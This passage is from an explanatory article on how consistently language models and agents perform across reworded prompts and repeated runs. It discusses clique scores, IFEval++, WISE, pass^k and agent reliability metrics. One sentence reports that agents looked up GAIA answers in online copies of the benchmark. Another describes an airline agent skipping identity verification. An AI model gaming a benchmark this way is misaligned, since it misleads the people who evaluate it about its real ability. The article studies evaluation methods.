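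Lunardi and colleagues found the same pattern at the bottom of the scale. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, accuracy and agreement correlated at 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so less accurate models tended to be more consistent. Six of the 34 models averaged 24% and had almost identical scores on each benchmark, which suggests they chose the same option every time. Consistency therefore follows accuracy only among models that are good enough at the task to give varied answers. All nine models in the 2026 study met that condition, since their lowest score, 34% on GPQA, was above the 25% expected from guessing.

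### IFEval++ and its cousin prompts

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, argue for measuring consistency separately. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and added nine "cousin prompts" for each one to form IFEval++. Their score, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a group only if it satisfies all *k* prompts, so the average over groups is an all-correct rate.

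Only three of the nine cousins are rephrasings. Another three add a harmless extra requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, and the last three change the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model could reasonably find these versions harder, so the groups of ten are not cliques. The original and its three rephrasings are much closer to being a clique.

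GPT-5 had the highest scores of the 46 models in the study:

| Prompts in the group | GPT-5 | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 85% |
| Original and three with an extra requirement | 86.5% | 85% |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7% | 85% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 66% |

Dong and colleagues emphasize GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 78.4%. The lower score is still well above the independence baseline, as most systems' scores are. Rephrasing accounts for only 5.5 of the 17.5 points lost. GPT-5 satisfied the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of the groups, so the remaining 12 points come from groups that it failed only because of the other six prompts.

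The study's main example of a changed ranking is Gemma 3 27B, which ranks 17th in accuracy among the 26 open models and 7th by reliable@10. Those ten places cover a small difference in accuracy, since the models ranked 7th to 17th are all between 84.3% and 87.6%, and the margin of error for a single model at that level is about 3 points. Over all 26 models, the two rankings have a correlation of almost 0.9.

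Llama 3.3 70B is a more convincing example, even though it ranks first among the open models on both measures. Its accuracy is 92.1%, less than a point above the 91.3% of the two models tied for second. On the original and three rephrasings together, which are close to equivalent, it scores 88.9%, while they score 80.8% and 81.5%. If errors were independent, the lead in accuracy would produce a gap of only 2.5 points. The actual gap is 7 or 8 points, so accuracy doesn't account for most of it.

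On a single requirement, clique scores can rank two models in the opposite order from accuracy. For the requirement to write the whole response in capital letters, the published percentages imply 25 groups of ten prompts. Llama 3.3 70B met the requirement on 82.4% of those 250 prompts and GPT-4.1 on 78.8%. But GPT-4.1 met it on all ten prompts in 13 groups, compared with 8 for Llama. With so few groups the reversal could be chance, but it is the same pattern as in the imaginary systems A and B.

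The size of the group can also affect the comparison. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on groups of two or three wordings, but GPT-4.1 mini pulled ahead as more rephrasings were added.

Running one prompt repeatedly may provide some of the same information as a clique score. For four models, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and counted how often all ten responses passed.

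| Model | Accuracy | All ten repeats | All ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. Llama leads Qwen3-8B by 4.5 points in accuracy, 14.6 on repeats and 12.2 on cousin prompts, so ten repeats separate these two at least as well as ten different prompts. Repeats cost as much to run, but nobody has to write or check rewordings. The cousin prompts ran with deterministic decoding, so the repeats are not a true control for them, and four models are too few to show whether repeats can replace rewording in general.

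### More members per clique

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, all-correct rates and any-correct rates for eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 variations per problem. The variations included paraphrases, changed names, a chef's or farmer's point of view, and problems rewritten as a program. A model checked that each variation kept the original answer. The results for six of the eight models on GSM8K are below.

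| Model | Original wording | All correct | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 27.6% | 98.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 15.2% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% |

The all-correct rate mostly follows accuracy. Across the three benchmarks, the two measures rank models in opposite orders for 6 of the 82 pairs that are not tied on either measure. Granite and Llama account for two of the six. On GSM8K, Granite is 3.6 points more accurate, but Llama's all-correct rate (the share of problems it gets right in every wording) is 3.6 points higher. The other reversals involve differences of 1.6 points or less in the all-correct rate, which is at most eight problems out of 500.

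Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models are the ones whose scores depend most on wording, which seems to contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Thakur and colleagues take what a model loses from rewording and subtract what it gains, and a model with 95% accuracy can lose far more than it can gain. GPT-OSS-20B loses 57 points on GSM8K and Mistral-7B loses 46. But GPT-OSS-20B keeps 40% of its correct answers under every variation, while Mistral-7B keeps 6%. GPT-OSS-20B also has fewer mixed cliques, 61% against 88%. On the harder MATH-Hard benchmark the order reverses, with 77% mixed cliques for GPT-OSS-20B and 47% for Mistral-7B, because there are more problems, over half of the total, that Mistral-7B gets wrong in every wording.

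These all-correct rates are less trustworthy than the ranking of the models. No human checked the variations, and some may be faulty. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers on the most damaging kind, which breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the paper's example, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information to find the total thickness of four books, and the excerpt of the rewording in the paper gives no thicknesses. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and grade the variations, the average loss fell from 45.9 points to between 34.0 and 36.2. The ranking of the models by how much they lost hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.98.

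### When one wording changes the leader

The largest changes in ranking come from instructions to write a set number of words. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes WISE, a test in which up to 13 models answered 100 simple requests with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The wording of the length instruction changed while the request and the required length stayed the same. Each model answered three times per wording, and a program counted the words. The main comparisons exclude two Gemini models because their saved answers were very short whatever length the instruction gave.

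For the remaining 11 models, the study compared the ranking under "Answer using exactly N words" with the rankings under five negative wordings. "Use no word count except N" changed the ranking most, reversing the order of 13 of the 54 model pairs (24.1%) that were not tied under either wording. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth to first.

Some pairs of models would change order even if the wording stayed the same. Zhan and colleagues ran the positive wording in two separate experiments, and 5 of the 55 model pairs (9%) are in a different order in the two sets of results. This gives a rough noise level for the other figures.

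| Instruction | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words", run again | 9% |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 7.4% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 12.7% |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N" | 16.4% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 18.5% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 24.1% |

The first negative wording reversed no more pairs than a repeat would, the second reversed only slightly more, and the last reversed well over twice as many.

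WISE also has a worst-form score, a model's accuracy on the wording it handles worst. This score takes the minimum after averaging over requests, so it doesn't show flips between wordings of the same request. The table's averages and worst scores are computed from the published results for the positive wording and the five negative ones.

| Model | "Answer using exactly N words" | "Use no word count except N" | Average of six wordings | Worst of six wordings |
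|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 24% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57% | 30% | 42% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 42% | 50% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 32% | 33% | 22% |

Opus has the best average score by more than 10 points, but it ranks only fourth when each model is scored on its worst wording. This drop is due to a single instruction, "Use no word count except N". Without it, Opus's worst score would be 60% and it would rank first again, well ahead of GPT-5.5 at 43%. A ranking by worst wording can therefore depend as much on which wordings the tester chose as on the models.

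Unclear meaning and odd phrasing don't fully explain the lower scores. Five people judged whether each wording required exactly N words. They said yes in 18 of 20 cases for "Use no word count except N" and in every case for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", which still lowered the models' average score by 12.2 points. In a follow-up with nine models, Opus scored 36%, behind four other models, on the clear, positive instruction "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Sonnet scored 60% on it, about the same as on the usual wording.

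Systems with similar accuracy on one wording can score very differently on an equivalent one. Haiku and DeepSeek V4 Pro were one percentage point apart on the positive version of a word-count instruction, but on "Avoid using any number of words other than N", DeepSeek scored 39% and Haiku 4%. When the instruction was to use a certain keyword exactly once, GPT-4.1 mini scored 92% and Sonnet 88% on the positive version, but on a version with "avoid", GPT-4.1 mini fell to 38% while Sonnet scored 91%.

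Counting words exactly is hard for these models, and they succeeded only about half the time even with the positive wording. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six models averaged 89% on the positive wording and 81% on the worst one. Sonnet scored at least 98.7% on all three wordings. This fits Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that wording matters less on easier tasks, although Haiku still dropped from 74% to 49%.

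### Close rivals in a wide field

A correlation as strong as the one Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found can coexist with large differences between similar models. Among children aged 2 to 16, age predicts height very well, but it can't be used to predict which of two ten-year-olds is taller. Task difficulty plays a similar role here. In the study's table of accuracy scores, about 87% of the variance is between datasets and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. The 92.4% figure is therefore mostly due to all nine models being both more accurate and more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science.

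The published figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much consistency varies among equally accurate models. Based on the reported slope and share of explained variance, results typically fall about 5.6 points from the trend line. The difference in consistency between two equally accurate models would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points. That is much smaller than the gap between IMDB and GPQA, but larger than most differences in accuracy between the leading models on a benchmark.

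A clique score is more likely to change a ranking when the systems are close in accuracy. A system that is 30 points more accurate than another will almost certainly have a higher all-correct rate too, but when two systems are within a few points of each other, accuracy is a poor guide to which is more consistent. Buyers usually compare systems this close, because they choose among a few strong systems for one task.

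*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, shows the same effect for ordinary scores. It tested 15 models with three versions of the prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The top and bottom groups stayed the same, but models in the middle often changed places, since a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model by several ranks. Tables that list only ranks make these changes look more important than they are.

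A developer can also exploit this sensitivity. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard for embedding models that lets contributors choose the prompt for their own model. bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt and the other models used their default prompts. A party that chose the prompts for every model could put any of them first, including the one in last place. A clique score with fixed wordings would remove this freedom, provided the developers did not choose the wordings.

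Changing the grader's instructions can also reorder systems, even when the test questions stay the same. *Flaw or Artifact?* found that model rankings agreed more closely across templates when a judge model replaced rigid scoring, but the judge has its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave one judge five paraphrases of its instructions and had it grade four models. On SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions with definite answers, Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged only 0.18. Four models form just six pairs, and strong models probably score close together on such questions, so a few changed grades could reorder them. A tester who compares closely matched systems by clique score should therefore also reword the judge's instructions and check that the ranking stays the same.

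## What do clique scores show about agents and other multi-step systems?

Most of the systems discussed so far answer questions in writing. Others write programs, search for documents or carry out tasks with software tools, and they produce more than a written answer, such as working code, a changed database or a record of intermediate steps. The tester has to decide whether results, steps or both should match, because two wordings of a task can lead to the same result by different steps, or to different results by nearly the same steps.

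### What should match

If two programs pass the same tests, it usually doesn't matter that they are built differently. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) relied on this in an early test of how changes to a prompt affect code-writing models. It used more than 30 kinds of change, such as rewording the description of a function, renaming it or reformatting the code around it. Human annotators found that over 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning. The paper's worst-case pass rate is an all-correct rate, calculated for each kind of change. It counts a problem as solved only if the model's code passes the tests for every altered version. The models in the study (CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J) are out of date, but the score suits any task whose result can be tested automatically.

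Checking only an agent's final result can miss important failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but without verifying the caller's identity. If the agent verifies identity for one wording of a request but not for another, both runs leave the database in the same state, but only one was safe. Requiring identical steps would be too strict, since an agent can reasonably ask for the travel date before or after the name. A tester can instead compare the results and check every run against the rules that matter.

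Scoring a single tool call involves the same choice. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, that counts a call as fully correct only if the tool and all its parameters match the key. It also scores the tool names and the parameters separately. In another example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" but searches the wrong date when a coworker writes "Friday AM". If both runs used the same tools in the same order, a score based only on tool names would show perfect agreement despite the wrong date.

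Rabanser and colleagues use two measures to compare whole sequences of steps. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1.

| Compared with "search, read, edit, test" | Mix of actions | Sequence |
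|---|---|---|
| search, edit, read, test | 1 | 0.5 |
| search, search, read, read, edit, edit, test, test | 1 | 0.5 |

Over repeated runs of the same task, agents score higher on the mix of actions than on their sequence. On one of the study's two benchmarks, for instance, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the sequence. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions but vary the order. That may be right, but the gap could also come from runs of different lengths. The second row of the table keeps the order and only repeats each step, and its scores are the same as the first row's.

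A clique test of an agent also has to start every member from the same state. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define an agent's consistency as the share of output pairs that agree across paraphrased prompts, and suggest resetting the agent's context between prompts. If the agent changes its environment, the tester has to restore that too, because an agent that cancels a subscription in response to the first wording can't cancel it again in response to the second.

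### Rewording a question for a retrieval system

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. Rewording the question can change which documents the search finds, how the model reads them, or both.

In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested such a system as a whole. They built a set of 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure, such as how vulnerable a city's power supply is to hurricanes. For each question, the system retrieved five research abstracts and wrote an answer. They then paraphrased the question, ran the system again and compared the two answers. The average similarity was 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.86 or 0.87 for Gemini 2.5, depending on which model did the evaluating.

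A system that gave every user the same general advice would do very well on this test. Shomee and colleagues therefore also changed the hazard or the location in the question, which should lead a good system to find other documents and write a different answer. Like a contrast set, these changed questions test whether the output changes when it should, which makes high similarity between paraphrases much more informative.

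Similarity between final answers doesn't show which part of the system was affected by the wording. To find out, a tester could give the new wording only to the search step, and then only to the language model. If the answers change mainly when the search step gets the new wording, a better search would help more than a better model. The test should also include repeated runs, as with Jack and colleagues' product recommendations.

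### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested how dependable agents are in a study first released in February 2026. The final version covers two benchmarks and 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA contains 165 questions that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated airline customer. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

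They computed twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers repeated runs, and robustness covers rewordings, tool failures and changes in data format. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and safety measures how often and how badly it breaks rules. Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups. It excludes safety because averaging could obscure rare but severe failures.

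The main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives these averages over the two benchmarks for an early model and a recent one:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
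| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Nearly all of the gain in reliability comes from predictability. Consistency is the same for both models, although GPT-5.5 is over four times as accurate.

Part of this follows from the formula for outcome consistency, one component of consistency. An agent runs each task five times, and if *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p̂* − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over tasks. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. Haiku's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.84, as high as that of the best agents, largely because it fails most tasks every time.

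The share of variance that falls within tasks is a fairer way to compare agents, for the same reason as with cliques. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance, so the published figures are enough to estimate this share. On GAIA, differences between repeated runs make up about 36% of the variance in Haiku's results. For an agent with the same outcome consistency but 73.3% accuracy, they make up about 20%, so that agent is steadier than Haiku by this measure. For GPT-5.5, however, the share is about 43%. Some recent models look steadier after this correction, but the finding that higher accuracy can come without steadier results still holds.

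The formula for outcome consistency corrects a normalization mistake in the first version of the study. The mistake gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so the old figures were the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. That share is a legitimate score, but a much stricter one than intended.

### What the prompt-robustness ratio misses

Prompt robustness is the only one of the twelve metrics designed to test rewording. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score is the capped ratio of accuracy on the paraphrases to accuracy on the original tasks.

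Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists scores on reworded tasks from 0.66 to 1.00, with an average of 0.82. The average on τ-bench is about 0.90, judging by the dashboard's combined figures. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each benchmark allows. A reworded airline request still leads to a small set of valid actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search and affect every later step. Most models scored close to 1 on tool failures and changed data formats, so sensitivity to rewording distinguishes the models better.

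Princeton also publishes τ-bench results for individual models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA prompt robustness | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.66 | 20.5% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 60.3% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks. But the score is a ratio, so the same loss of accuracy lowers it more for a weaker model. On GAIA, Haiku scores 0.66 with a loss of about 4 points of accuracy, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.91 with a loss of nearly 6.

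A more serious problem is that flips that cancel out don't change the ratio. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, each in its original wording and in one paraphrase.

| Tasks | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | success | success |
| 5 and 6 | success | failure |
| 7 and 8 | failure | success |
| 9 and 10 | failure | failure |

The agent succeeds on six of the ten tasks with each wording, so its prompt robustness is 0.6/0.6 = 1.0, a perfect score, even though paraphrasing changed the outcome of four tasks. The all-correct rate is 40%, and the any-correct rate is 80%. If the agent had also succeeded on the paraphrased version of task 9, the ratio would have been 0.7/0.6, but the score would still be 1 because the metric is capped there.

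A score below 1 does prove that some results changed. The top agent in the GAIA table has an accuracy of 68.5% and a prompt robustness of 0.77, so it succeeded on about 53% of the paraphrased attempts. At least 16 in every 100 results must have changed, and more did if some changes cancelled out.

An agent can have a perfect prompt robustness ratio even if its results change between wordings. One agent has a prompt robustness of 1.00 on GAIA but an outcome consistency of 0.58, which implies that two runs of the same task in the same wording differ in success about 26% of the time. Results that unstable almost certainly also flipped between wordings, but the ratio doesn't reflect this. GPT-5.5 also has a perfect ratio on τ-bench, though its results there are more stable, with two identical runs differing about 11% of the time.

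Some of the losses may also come from paraphrases that changed the meaning of the request. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a program then removed stray formatting and dropped any under ten characters. Those steps can't catch a change of meaning. In an example from a more heavily reworded set, "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me", three in total. An agent could reasonably check fewer than three, and the final database would then differ from the target. The main results use paraphrases in the hurried-user style instead, but the same model wrote them by a similar procedure.

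On GAIA, the original wording may have an unfair advantage as well. Rabanser and colleagues found many cases in which an agent looked up the answer in an online copy of the benchmark. They blocked the common copies for the final version. If others remain, an agent is more likely to find them by searching for the exact question than for a loose paraphrase.

### Repeated runs and rewordings together

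The best-known reliability score for agents, pass^k, also uses repeated runs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it with *τ-bench* as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. It is calculated with the subset formula for cliques, using runs in place of wordings. The more common pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. With GPT-4o, then a leading model, pass^8 was below 25% on a set of retail tasks.

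Pass^k and outcome consistency treat failure differently, as the scores for a single task show.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency but a pass^k of 0. Pass^k therefore suits someone who needs the task done every time, while outcome consistency measures how predictable the result is, good or bad.

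Neither score tests wording, but a clique score needs repeated runs as a control, because two runs of the same agent can differ in both their actions and their outcomes (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every run, whatever the wording. Another always succeeds on the original wording and on four of five paraphrases, and always fails on the fifth. The table shows the results of the outcome-consistency formula for five repeats of the original and for one run of each paraphrase, averaged over many such tasks.

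| Agent | Five repeats | Five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every run | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fails on one paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Both agents have an ordinary accuracy of 80% on the paraphrases. The first agent's failures are random, so trying again will often work. The second agent can't handle certain wordings, so rephrasing the request will help but repeating it won't.

Rabanser and colleagues already have the results for this comparison, since they ran five repeats and five paraphrases of each task. Applying their consistency formula to the paraphrases would produce a clique score without another run. The effect of rewording would be harder to isolate on τ-bench, because a language model plays the customer and its messages can vary between repeats. The repeated-run score may therefore already reflect some rewording.

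### Are larger models less consistent?

Two of these studies suggest that larger models, though usually more accurate, may be less stable. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest Qwen3 model tested was the most stable of seven models, and that larger models were more fragile.

Each model solved 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions, with one run per version. The versions included a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts, longer and shorter texts, and an academic or business setting. Despite the paper's title, the test involved no tools or actions. A program scored each solution by comparing its embedding with that of a reference solution. A result counted as stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score on the original problem.

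Three of the model families include a smaller and a larger model:

| Model | Stable results | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |

The larger model has a higher count of stable results in two of the three families, but a smaller average change in score only in the gpt-oss family. Qwen3 is the only family in which the smaller model is more stable on both measures, and its lead in stable results is 15 out of 152. The largest model therefore isn't always the most stable, but these figures don't show that stability falls with size.

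The scores are also weak evidence about correctness, because they depend on embeddings. Responses could be at most 1,024 tokens long, so models that write out long reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, may sometimes have run out of space before reaching an answer. The percentages of stable results correspond to counts out of 152, which covers all eight versions of the 19 problems. They therefore include an unchanged repeat and a "contrastive" version, which adds a comparison with another scenario. De Zarzà and colleagues describe the contrastive version as not strictly preserving the meaning.

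Rabanser and colleagues found that agents using smaller models were often at least as consistent over repeated runs as those using larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. That could explain differences in the sequence of steps, but a simpler explanation for the smaller models' consistent outcomes is that they often fail. Comparing small and large models of similar accuracy would help to separate the two explanations.
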